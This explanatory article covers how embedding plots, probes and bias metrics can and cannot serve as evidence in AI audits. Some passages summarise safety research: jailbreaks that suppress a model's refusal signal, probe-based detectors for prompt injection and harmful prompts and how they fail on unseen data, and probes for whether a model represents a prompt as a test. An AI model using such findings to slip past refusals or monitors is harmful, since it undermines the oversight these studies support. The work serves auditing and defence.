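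The effect size can mislead too. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) gives two examples from the original tests. Young people's names are more associated with pleasant words than old people's names are (effect size 1.21), and musical instruments are more associated with pleasant words than weapons are (1.53). The results look alike, but weapons are associated with unpleasant words, while old people's names are associated with pleasant words, only less strongly than young people's names are.

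Invented numbers show how this happens:

| | Average s in X | Average s in Y | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets lean towards A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| The sets lean in opposite directions | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| As above, with every difference ten times smaller | 0.003 | −0.003 | 0.005 | 1.2 |

The effect size in the third row has a weakness similar to that of t-SNE. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a barely measurable difference can produce a large effect size. Wolfe and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an effect size for each target set and the average similarity for each of the four pairs of sets. When they did this for the ten original tests, they found five different patterns of association that the single effect sizes did not show.

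Association tests also depend on the chosen words and on whether cosine similarity is meaningful in the model. In some language models, nearly all vectors point in similar directions, which distorts cosine comparisons. Yarrabelly and colleagues considered a sentence-based version of the test unreliable for BERT because its results changed erratically when they added context. But a reader with the model and the word lists can repeat an association test, and doesn't have to interpret a plot's layout.

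### Selection rates and impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, instead bases bias audits on the selection rates and impact ratios described earlier. These measure a hiring tool's results for groups of people, so the auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Suppose a tool assesses 100 applicants from each of four groups:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
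|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |

Men and women each have a selection rate of 25%, and so do white and Black applicants. Impact ratios calculated separately for sex and race would therefore all be 1.00. The disparity appears only when sex and race are combined, so it matters that the law also requires ratios for the combined categories. By a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a disparity worth investigating.

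An impact ratio doesn't show why selection rates differ or account for differences in qualifications. It is also unstable for small groups. If only ten people in a group apply, one decision changes the group's selection rate by ten percentage points. Auditors should therefore publish the number of applicants beside each ratio.

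## If groups separate in the embeddings, what does that say about how the model behaves?

Even a faithful plot of two separate groups is weak evidence that a model treats them differently. The embeddings may come from another model, the groups may differ in wording rather than in the property the auditor cares about, and the difference may not affect the audited model's replies. Still, embeddings sometimes reveal problems that tests of a model's replies miss.

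### Whose embeddings are they?

If an auditor uses a separate encoder to plot the prompts sent to a chatbot, the plot can't show how the chatbot processes them, because the chatbot played no part in making it. The plot would stay the same if the company replaced the chatbot with a different model. A plot of replies is more informative, since the chatbot wrote them. If its replies to men and women form separate clusters, it probably writes to them differently. An encoder can also be the system under audit, as with the CV search tool mentioned earlier.

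Hidden states do come from the audited model, but the choice of token can change what the clusters mean. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless prompts, some of which the model refused and some it accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states clustered by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole input, which follows some formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model refused. A harmful prompt that the model accepted therefore clustered with the harmful prompts at the first position and with the accepted prompts at the second.

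Most audit plots would hide this distinction. If the auditor includes only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it accepts, the embeddings at either token form the same two clusters, and the plot doesn't show whether harmfulness or refusal separates them.

Text added after the prompt can also affect whether groups separate. David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) includes t-SNE plots of hidden states from Google's Gemma-4-12B. Malicious and benign prompts were mixed together until the researchers appended a short instruction to classify the input. David and Fomin call the plots "illustrative" and rely on a numerical test. They took the direction from the average benign prompt to the average malicious one, leaving out one source of attacks, and measured how well it separated the left-out attacks from benign prompts. The AUROC rose from 0.74 to about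 0.93 when they appended any text at all.

In this design, the system discards the appended instruction before the model replies, so the separated hidden states don't affect the reply. The clearer plot shows what the model can represent when asked to classify a prompt, which may differ from what it represents when answering one.

### What separates the groups?

Harmful and harmless prompts often come from different datasets, so they may also differ in length, topic and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much such differences affect probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from embeddings. They used seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and took the final layer's hidden state at each prompt's last token.

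When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three datasets the probes had never seen. They also built controlled tests for three of the models:

- **Replaced words.** GPT-4o swapped harmful words for harmless ones but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".
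- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o then reworded these harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the originals.
- **Alarming words.** These prompts were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | Both | Above 98% |
| Unseen harmless dataset | Harmless | 79% to 95% |
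| Unseen harmful datasets | Harmful | 0% to 43% |
| Harmful words replaced | Harmless | 8% to 37% |
| Replaced, then paraphrased | Harmless | 83% to 100% |
| Alarming words | Harmless | About 20% to 60% |

Wang and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy on unseen datasets as 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points on harmful ones. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, regardless of their content.

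The probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites in the word-replacement test, which suggests that they relied heavily on phrasing. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets. Using the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem, and neither did other types of probe.

The recovery after paraphrasing is less convincing. The probes tended to call unfamiliar prompts harmless, so they might have called the paraphrased prompts harmless only because the wording was new. Testing paraphrased *harmful* prompts as well would have shown whether the probes could still recognise harm.

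A gap between two datasets in a plot can have the same cause as a probe's high accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' PCA plots, the harmless rewrites lay among the harmful originals, and unseen datasets formed their own clusters. An auditor who plotted only the original datasets would see two clean groups and might conclude that the model recognises harm, but the plot would show only that the model represents the two datasets differently.

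The models may recognise harm even though the probes failed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, each was at least 96.5% accurate on all four datasets tested.

Training on more varied data also helps. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on many datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts and tested them on a dataset left out of training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training data included prompts from every dataset. This drop is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, partly because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, regardless of the cutoff between harmful and harmless.

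A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset from the hidden states in Fomin's study, and was correct 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was often enough to label the prompt correctly. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the lower score on unseen datasets, because removing 14 features identified as shortcuts hardly changed that score.

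Switching between a text encoder and the model's hidden states doesn't remove this problem. Prompts from the same dataset were more similar than prompts from different datasets in both the encoder (0.635 versus 0.545) and the hidden states (0.751 versus 0.662).

A difference in template can separate groups even when their lengths match. Devbunova (2026, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the ordinary ones 113, so Devbunova selected ordinary prompts similar in length to the test prompts. The probe still learned to separate the two groups almost perfectly. But when Devbunova rewrote ordinary prompts in a test format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests.

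Devbunova then trained a probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, and this error fell to 7.2%, so the hidden states did contain information beyond the format. It's less clear that this information was about being tested, because all the ordinary prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one dataset and the test prompts came from others. The new probe also didn't label any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known safety tests, as tests.

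### Does the model use the difference?

Suppose the auditor has ruled out these other explanations, and a hiring model's hidden states really do separate applicants by gender. The model may still ignore gender when it scores them. In a toy model, the hidden state has two coordinates: years of experience, e, and gender, g, which is −5 for men and 5 for women. The model calculates an applicant's score as

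score = e + w × g

If w = 0, gender has no effect on the score. If w = −0.2, a woman scores 2 points lower than a man with the same experience. The hidden states are identical in both cases, and so is any plot of them, because w is applied in a later step.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) states the general point in terms of information. Let Z be the property of interest, R the final hidden state, S the model's scores for the possible answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. Then

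H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once you know the quantity after the bar. The model computes the scores from the hidden state and the answer from the scores, and each step can lose information about Z but can't add any. An ideal probe could therefore always learn at least as much from the hidden state as from the answer, and finding a property there doesn't mean that it affects the answer.

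To test whether a model uses a property, researchers intervene on the hidden states and check whether the output changes. They can remove the property, replace it with the value from another input, or push the hidden state in the property's direction. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that the intervention must also be selective, because damaging unrelated information could alter the output too.

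Two studies of other kinds of neural network show that a readable property may have little effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many puzzle features, but removing them had weak effects or effects similar to those of random changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some final-layer hidden states that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing hidden states changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count from them. So a property may affect the output even if a plot shows no visible separation.

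Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used interventions to study racial bias in two small language models. The models decided whether to admit or hire invented applicants whose names suggested their race. Nguyen and Tan searched for a part of the hidden state that, when changed, would affect the decision as changing the applicant's name does. In 74% to 85% of cases, swapping this part between applicants gave the same decision as changing the name.

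Replacing this part of each applicant's hidden state with an average across races reduced bias in Gemma's decisions by 37% to 57%. This is much stronger evidence that race affects the decisions than a plot of applicants coloured by race would be. However, the replaced part had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it may have contained information besides race. The intervention also sometimes failed when the prompt template changed, so a result for one template may not apply to another.

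Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between harmfulness and refusal by intervening on a model's hidden state. They asked the model whether a harmless request, such as making a cake, could cause harm. Pushing the hidden state in the direction of harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it in the direction of refusal left the answer at "No". The first result supports the claim that the model uses the harmfulness direction when it judges a request. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal.

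### Does bias in embeddings predict biased decisions?

Studies suggest that bias in word embeddings is an unreliable guide to bias in the systems that use them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of systems that either detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to. They made the embeddings more or less biased, measured the change with WEAT, and checked whether the systems' errors became more or less unequal between groups.

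The researchers found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. The clearest positive correlation was moderate and appeared in the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings. It disappeared with fastText embeddings, and some correlations for Spanish hate speech were negative. The researchers also used t-SNE plots to confirm that their changes had moved the clusters of words. Visible changes in the embeddings therefore didn't bring predictable changes in the systems' bias.

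Later work suggests that mismatched measurements explain part of this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the tests of the systems. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation in earlier work vanished when bias in a language model's representations and bias in its outputs were measured on different datasets (r² = 0.025). An auditor therefore can't assume that bias measured in embeddings on one set of texts will predict decisions about another.

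The evidence on current language models is also mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures for a model's underlying bias and for its bias in prompted tasks, and concluded that bias can carry over from one to the other.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that the links eight recent models made between surnames and social status carried over little into their decisions. Each model spread 100 probability points over possible levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points for high status than common ones. The models then scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the names changed. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. The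 other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20. With so few models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether the two are related. The results for individual models are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62 points, but almost no bias in its decisions. The study measured associations through prompts rather than embeddings, so it is only indirect evidence about what a plot would show.

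In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested eight older models on 21 stereotypes and found significantly biased decisions for 19 of them. Their measure of association, which used prompts as the decision tests did, predicted decisions better than measures based on embeddings.

The type of decision may explain why the two studies disagree. Bai and colleagues had models divide two roles, such as executive and secretary, between two people, and designed each choice to match a stereotype. Abdullah X gave the models each applicant's relevant qualifications. A model may rely on a stereotype only when it lacks better evidence, so auditors would need to test decisions like the ones the system will make.

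### When hidden states reveal more than outputs

Hidden states can help auditors understand why a model failed. If a jailbreak succeeds, the output shows only that the model complied. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the hidden states still resembled those of harmful prompts. They also built a detector that judges a prompt by this resemblance instead of the refusal signal. On prompts that try to persuade a model to comply, the detector was 75% accurate using Qwen2's hidden states, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

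Asking a model about a prompt can also miss information in its hidden states. Fomin compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the same model's answers when asked to identify attacks. For instructions hidden in emails and other documents, the probe caught 68% of attacks, while the best practical version of the question caught 46% at the same false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for openly harmful requests, where asking the model worked much better than a probe. Which method works better seems to depend on the type of attack and on how varied the probe's training data are.

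Output tests can miss bias if they cover too few situations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models which seemed fair in simple hiring tests showed race and gender biases of up to 12% when prompts included realistic details, such as information about company culture. If an auditor can easily read applicants' race from the hidden states, that is a good reason to test the model's decisions in more settings, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

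## Which checks would let a plot count as evidence?

A plot of embeddings can count as evidence in an audit if measurements that don't depend on it support the same claim. Researchers disagree about whether such plots belong in published work, but both critics and defenders want findings tested on the original data. An auditor can do this with six checks, each of which misses problems that another catches. The first is done before the plot is made, and the last tests the model's behaviour.

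### Should researchers publish these plots?

The fullest case against the plots comes from biology, where Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared t-SNE and UMAP plots of cells with the underlying gene measurements. On average, fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space were also among its 30 nearest in the plot. They also merged two sets of pancreas cells with each of two competing methods. Both methods mixed the sets to a similar degree in the original space, but in the UMAP plots one seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. An auditor who used such plots to compare two debiasing methods could likewise conclude that one worked better when both worked about equally well.

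Chari and Pachter's best-known argument uses Picasso, a program they wrote that fits the dots into any chosen outline while preserving some of the original distances. Its elephant-shaped plot reflected the distances between cell types, and the spread within them, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counter-productive even for exploration, because viewers can't tell the method's quirks from features of the data.

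Irizarry objects more narrowly that UMAP is fine for exploration, but a plot presented as a result will mislead many readers of a biology paper because few of them know how UMAP works. For example, UMAP split the random points into clusters, and rerunning the simulation gave a different picture each time. The objection applies even more to audits, whose readers include executives and regulators.

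Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that it depends on measuring only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot were of the same type as the cell. More than 90% were in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, compared with less than 62% in the PCA and elephant plots. No plot kept as many as 40% of a cell's original nearest neighbours, so the replacements in the t-SNE and UMAP plots were mostly other cells of the same type. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured methods that show clusters, but simulated cells with known types gave the same result.

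This answers the elephant example well, but Lause and colleagues don't discuss the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper, including the misleading pictures of mixing. The two teams also got different results on how well neighbours predict a cell's label. Chari and Pachter found that 50 neighbours in the plot predicted labels less accurately than 50 neighbours in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues, using ten neighbours and mostly different data, found that the plot did as well or better. An auditor can't assume that either result will hold for a chatbot's prompts.

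Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the original space. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances may not be worth preserving. In an audit, this difference could mislead readers, who will probably assume that two clusters far apart in the plot are equally far apart in the model.

Despite their disagreement, Lause and colleagues say that researchers should validate any insight from a plot in the high-dimensional data and shouldn't use the plot for further calculations. De Bodt and colleagues also accept the plots, but if one plays a big role in a paper, they want the paper's authors to state the plot's limits, report how faithful it is and provide alternative plots.

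### Write the claim down before plotting

The first check is to write down a claim specific enough to turn out false. "The model represents harmful prompts differently" is too vague. A better claim is that a linear classifier trained on layer 16 will correctly label at least 90% of new prompts, including prompts from a source it hasn't seen. The auditor also chooses the sample, the layer and the plot's settings in advance.

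Fixing both the settings and the claim before plotting prevents the auditor from making 100 plots and building the claim around the best one. Fixing only the settings isn't enough. STAR did that but still described the same map in two conflicting ways.

The claim will often come from a plot, in which case the auditor can explore one half of the texts and test the claim on the other half. The auditor should run that test in the original embedding space rather than add the second half to the existing plot. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new texts. UMAP does, but when Chari and Pachter used it to add completely random points to a plot of cells, the points formed a structure resembling that of the cells.

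A claim written down in advance can still be a poor one, because the auditor may have chosen the wrong encoder or two badly matched groups.

### Report the settings and show a sweep

The second check is whether another team could rebuild the plot and whether its pattern survives other reasonable choices. For this, the report needs to state:

- the model or encoder, with its version, layer and token
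- how the auditor chose the texts, how many are in each group, and which ones the auditor removed
- any preprocessing, such as an initial PCA, and the distance measure
- the perplexity, starting positions, random seeds, number of steps and software version

An appendix can then show a sweep, for example four perplexities with three seeds each, in 12 small plots. De Bodt and colleagues suggest that researchers also state in the text which range of settings they tried. A sweep can reveal differences that appear only at some settings. In some of Chari and Pachter's plots, a population of cells seemed to exist in embryos grown one way but not another, and the difference disappeared at other settings.

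A sweep still uses the same texts throughout. DynamicViz, a tool for checking such plots, instead draws repeated random samples from the data, plots each one and measures how much the distances between neighbouring dots vary. This can reveal a pattern that depends on a few texts. However, a sample can include the same text several times, and t-SNE gives exact copies much of each other's neighbour weight, leaving less for other texts. Plotting random subsets of, say, 80% of the texts would avoid this.

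Neither method detects a distortion that appears in every plot. Bergam and colleagues proved that weakly and strongly separated data can have the same set of possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity, so an exaggerated gap may appear throughout the sweep.

### Measure how faithful the plot is

The third check compares the plot with the embeddings. Neighbour preservation and the correlation between original and plotted distances are useful summary measures. They capture different properties, so the auditor should choose the one that suits the claim. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers on unreliable analysis with such plots, also stresses matching the measure to the task. Many of the papers it reviewed proposed new projection methods, while few dealt with evaluating or interpreting the plots.

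It is hard to say what score is good enough. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ask "what does a stress of 0.2 mean?", where stress measures the total error in the distances. De Bodt and colleagues note that usually nobody knows the best score a flat plot could achieve on a given dataset. A random baseline helps a little. With 1,000 texts, randomly scattered dots would preserve about 1% of each text's ten nearest neighbours. A score of 30% would be far better than chance, but the plot would still lose seven of every ten neighbours.

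An exaggerated gap can also leave both numbers unchanged. In the earlier example, adding 100 to every squared distance reduced the silhouette score from 0.67 to 0.04, but each text kept the same neighbours, so neighbour preservation would not change. The distance correlation wouldn't change either, because the example had only two distances, one within groups and one between them, and rescaling distances or adding a constant doesn't affect correlation. Comparing the silhouette score in the plot with the score in the original space would reveal the exaggeration.

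A single score for a whole plot also doesn't show which parts are distorted. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) built *t-viSNE*, a tool that shows density and neighbour preservation for different parts of a t-SNE plot. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes newer software that flags points close together in the original data but far apart in the plot, or the reverse. An auditor can use such tools to check a particular cluster before making a claim about it.

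### Find the dots that are in the wrong place

Some tools score every dot. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, developed one for cells that could also work for texts. For each point, scDEED makes two lists of distances, both measured in the plot:

- the distances to the nearest half of the other points in the original space, in order of their original closeness
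- the distances to the nearest half of the other points in the plot, in order of their closeness there

The reliability score is the correlation between the two lists. Suppose each list has four distances. A text's four nearest neighbours in the original space are at distances 1, 2, 9 and 4 in the plot, and its four nearest neighbours in the plot are at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 0.58, because one of the original neighbours is far away in the plot.

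scDEED decides which scores are low by shuffling each feature independently across the cells, plotting the shuffled data and recalculating the scores. It labels a dot "dubious" if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and "trustworthy" if it is at or above the 95th.

Xia and colleagues tested this on a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. At the original perplexity of 40, 4.77% of the dots were dubious. One type of neuron appeared in two clusters, and all the dots in one of them were dubious. The two clusters had nearly identical gene activity, so the split was probably an artefact. At a perplexity of 230, which minimised the number of dubious dots, the two clusters merged and 0.51% of the dots in the plot were dubious. In a plot of harmful replies, a similar split could lead an auditor to report two types of failure instead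 of one.

The test is lenient, though. It can pass a dot whose neighbours in the plot match its neighbours in the original data no better than they would for a typical dot in a plot of shuffled data. A low share of dubious dots is therefore only weak evidence that the plot is reliable.

*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, which introduced the singularity score for spurious small clusters, also defines a perturbation score for exaggerated gaps. The method keeps every other dot fixed, changes one text's embedding slightly and calculates where its dot would go. If f(x) is the best position for a text with embedding x, and yᵢ is the dot's current position, the score is

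max ‖f(xᵢ + λe) − yᵢ‖

where λ is the size of the change and e is one of six directions, forwards and backwards along the first three PCA directions.

The researchers showed why this works using two overlapping Gaussian clouds. They added one point and moved it steadily from one cloud's centre to the other's. Near the middle, moving it one hundredth of that distance made its dot jump from one cluster to the other. t-SNE had turned a gradual transition into a gap, and points near the jump get high scores. If many prompts beside a gap have high scores, some of them probably belong partly to both clusters, which the plot hides.

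The perturbation score can also help find unusual cases hidden in a t-SNE plot. The researchers plotted photographs of objects and animals together with images of textures, and some textures landed inside clusters such as deer or trucks. Within three such clusters, the score picked out the textures with an average AUROC of 0.75. That is good enough to help an auditor decide which texts to read first, but not to show that nothing unusual remains.

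Computing time may be a problem. On a laptop, the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point, or about two days for 5,000 points. Using approximations and focusing on points at the edges of clusters reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes in total. Computing singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 16 seconds.

Both scores are based on the assumption that a single text hardly affects the rest of the plot. In tests with 5,000 points, adding or removing one point changed the layout by only about 3% to 4%. But the assumption fails in cases like Bergam and colleagues' experiment, where one planted point made two clusters disappear.

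The tools often disagree. When t-SNE split a rolled-up sheet of simulated points in two, the perturbation score marked the split, while scDEED flagged most of the sheet. Xia and colleagues criticise another tool, EMBEDR, for flagging most of the *Hydra* cells. Each team found that its own tool worked best. An auditor can use the flagged dots to choose which texts to read, but shouldn't assume a plot is reliable because few dots are flagged.

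### Test the claim in the original space

The fourth check matters most for claims about embeddings, because it doesn't use the plot. For claims about labelled groups, a simple first measure is neighbour label agreement, the share of each text's nearest neighbours in the original space that have the same label. With two groups of equal size, agreement would be about 50% if the labels were unrelated to the embeddings. Chari and Pachter used this measure to show that their plots misrepresented mixing.

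The next step is to train a classifier on some of the texts and test it on the others. The auditor should keep all translations and paraphrases of a prompt in the same set, or the classifier will be tested on near-copies of its training data. The auditor should also hold out at least one whole source for testing, since probes that do very well on familiar datasets can fail on new ones.

The auditor can then run a permutation test, as in WEAT, by shuffling the group labels many times and repeating the whole calculation, including any training. If b of m shuffles give a result at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

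p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If four of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If the prompts come in pairs that differ only in the group, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs. With thousands of prompts, even a trivial difference can produce a small p-value, so the auditor should also report the accuracy or distance.

### Why testing for clusters needs different data

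Shuffling labels tests whether the groups differ, not whether the embeddings form clusters. It leaves every embedding where it is, so any clusters are still there after the shuffle. Two invented datasets show the difference:

| Embeddings | Do the groups differ? | Are there clusters? |
|---|---|---|
| One round cloud, with prompts by men on the left and prompts by women on the right | Yes | No |
| Two clusters, one about sport and one about cooking, each half by men and half by women | No | Yes |

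To test for clusters, the auditor needs comparison data that have no clusters but otherwise resemble the real embeddings. The auditor runs the same clustering method on both and checks whether the real data score clearly better, for example on silhouette score in the original space. The auditor can also run t-SNE on the comparison data with the same settings. If that plot has similar islands, the islands in the real plot are not evidence of clusters.

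The choice of comparison data affects the result. Shuffling each coordinate separately, as scDEED does, removes clusters but also every correlation between coordinates. Irizarry's random points came from one Gaussian with three strongly correlated variables, so they form a long, thin cloud. Shuffling each variable would make the cloud round, and the original might then look more structured than the comparison only because it is longer.

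Drawing the comparison data from a Gaussian with the same correlations avoids this problem. But real embeddings can differ from a Gaussian in other ways, such as being lopsided, so looking more clustered than the comparison data still doesn't prove that they contain clusters. No standard solution exists. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues left the problem of clusters appearing in random data for future work, and de Bodt and colleagues list verifying visible clusters among the field's open problems.

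The labels also have to come from a source other than the embeddings. If an auditor runs a clustering algorithm on the embeddings, uses the clusters as labels and then shuffles those labels, the test will nearly always find a difference, because the algorithm put similar points under the same label. A plot that agrees with the clusters adds little evidence, because the two may share an input. Chari and Pachter note that common cell-analysis software gives the same table of neighbours to both the clustering algorithm and the plotting method.

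### Match the groups, then test behaviour

The fifth check is for other explanations of a real difference. The auditor compares prompts of similar length from the same topic and source, or writes pairs that differ only in the property of interest. If the sample is too small for close matching, the auditor can shuffle labels only within each source and topic, so that differences between sources can't produce a significant result by themselves.

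A classifier that uses only a simple feature, such as prompt length, provides a useful baseline. If it predicts the group with 90% accuracy and a classifier trained on the hidden states reaches 92%, the hidden states may contain little information about the group besides prompt length. Matching the prompts across groups controls only for the differences that the auditor thinks of. Devbunova's prompts had similar lengths, but the probe still relied on their format.

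Matching can also remove part of what the auditor wants to study. Suppose speakers of one dialect ask a chatbot about housing benefits more often than other users do, and the chatbot answers those questions badly. Matching by topic would hide the fact that these speakers get bad answers more often. The auditor could report results for both the prompts people really send and the matched prompts.

The sixth check is to test the model's behaviour. For a claim about unequal treatment, an auditor would compare refusals, errors or decisions on matched inputs. For a claim that the model uses a property, the auditor would intervene on the hidden states. Behavioural tests can miss rare situations and don't explain why a failure happens, so they complement the tests on embeddings.

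### Plots designed for one question

An auditor who still wants a picture can choose one that shows the relevant measurement. Irizarry followed the UMAP plot of ancestry with box plots of each population's positions along the first PCA direction, which made the overlap between groups easy to see. An auditor could draw one histogram of distances within groups and another of distances between groups. Chari and Pachter suggest heat maps and tree diagrams for relationships between clusters.

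Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBreak*, designed a plot for studying jailbreaks. They trained a linear probe to predict harmfulness from a hidden state h:

P(harmful) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and w is the direction in which predicted harmfulness rises fastest. In their plot, the horizontal axis is each prompt's position along w, and the vertical axis is the first PCA direction of what remains after removing w. This makes the boundary between "harmful" and "not harmful" a vertical line, and a dot's distance from that line has a definite meaning, unlike any distance in a t-SNE plot.

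But fitting the axis to the labels can itself create separation. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 3,600 examples. Each hidden state in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in their case studies, has 4,096 numbers. With more numbers per hidden state than examples, a plot of the training examples could show a perfect gap even if the labels were random.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training the probe without the examples they planned to analyse. The probe was 76% accurate in early layers and up to 93% in later ones on another 400 examples held out for validation. A fitted plot in an audit should likewise show only held-out texts and state the accuracy on them.

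Even a plot with a meaningful axis doesn't replace a test of behaviour. In one case study, a security researcher switched off neurons in layer 32 that seemed to promote harmful output. The dots moved farther from the boundary, which suggested that the model had become safer. But when the researcher switched off such neurons in every layer, the model became less safe, and its safety score fell to 0.5. The researcher concluded that some of these neurons help keep the model safe through their effects on later layers.

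### One audit from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot treats speakers of two English dialects differently. The auditor collects 500 prompts in each dialect and makes a t-SNE plot of the chatbot's hidden states from a middle layer. The plot shows two clearly separated clusters, one for each dialect. The auditor might hastily report that the chatbot "treats the two groups as entirely different".

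The auditor writes down two narrower claims before going further. The first is that the hidden states distinguish the dialects, and the second is that the chatbot refuses one group more often. The checks give these results:

| Check | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep of 12 plots | Gap in all 12 | The gap doesn't depend on one setting |
| Neighbour preservation | 31%, against 1% by chance | The plot is informative but loses most exact neighbours |
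| Silhouette score in the original space | 0.04 | The dialects are barely farther apart than prompts within a dialect |
| Classifier on new prompts | 96% correct | The hidden states distinguish the two sets of prompts |
| Same test after matching length, topic and source | 88% correct | Part of the difference came from something other than dialect |

The dialects are easy to tell apart but not far apart. The first claim therefore holds, but it would be wrong to claim that the model represents them as very different.

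The chatbot refused 60 of the 500 prompts in the first dialect (12%) and 45 of the 500 in the second (9%). The 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

3 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 500)

which runs from about −0.8 to 6.8. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with one dialect facing nearly 7 more refusals per 100 prompts. The auditor can't report either that the chatbot discriminates or that it treats the groups equally. If the true difference is 3 points, the auditor would need about 1,600 prompts per dialect for an 80% chance of detecting it.

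The auditor might need fewer prompts if each request were tested in both dialects. Suppose the auditor does this with 500 requests, and the chatbot refuses 35 in both dialects, 25 only in the first and 10 only in the second. The refusal rates are again 12% and 9%, but the interval for the difference is now about 0.7 to 5.3 points, because the comparison no longer includes differences between requests. This would be reasonable evidence of unequal treatment, and the auditor could present it without a plot.

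### Which measurement each claim needs

The measurements below use embeddings in the original space. If a claim is about how the model treats people, the auditor also needs to test the model's behaviour.

| Claim | Measurement | Comparison or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups are separate | Classifier accuracy on new texts if the claim is that the model can tell them apart, or the silhouette score if the claim is that they are far apart | Shuffle the labels, match the groups and leave out whole sources |
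| A group is tight or spread out | Average distance between all pairs of texts in the group | Use equal samples from comparable groups, and remove near-copies |
| Two groups are close or far apart | Average distance between texts in one group and texts in the other | Compare with the distances from each to several similar groups |
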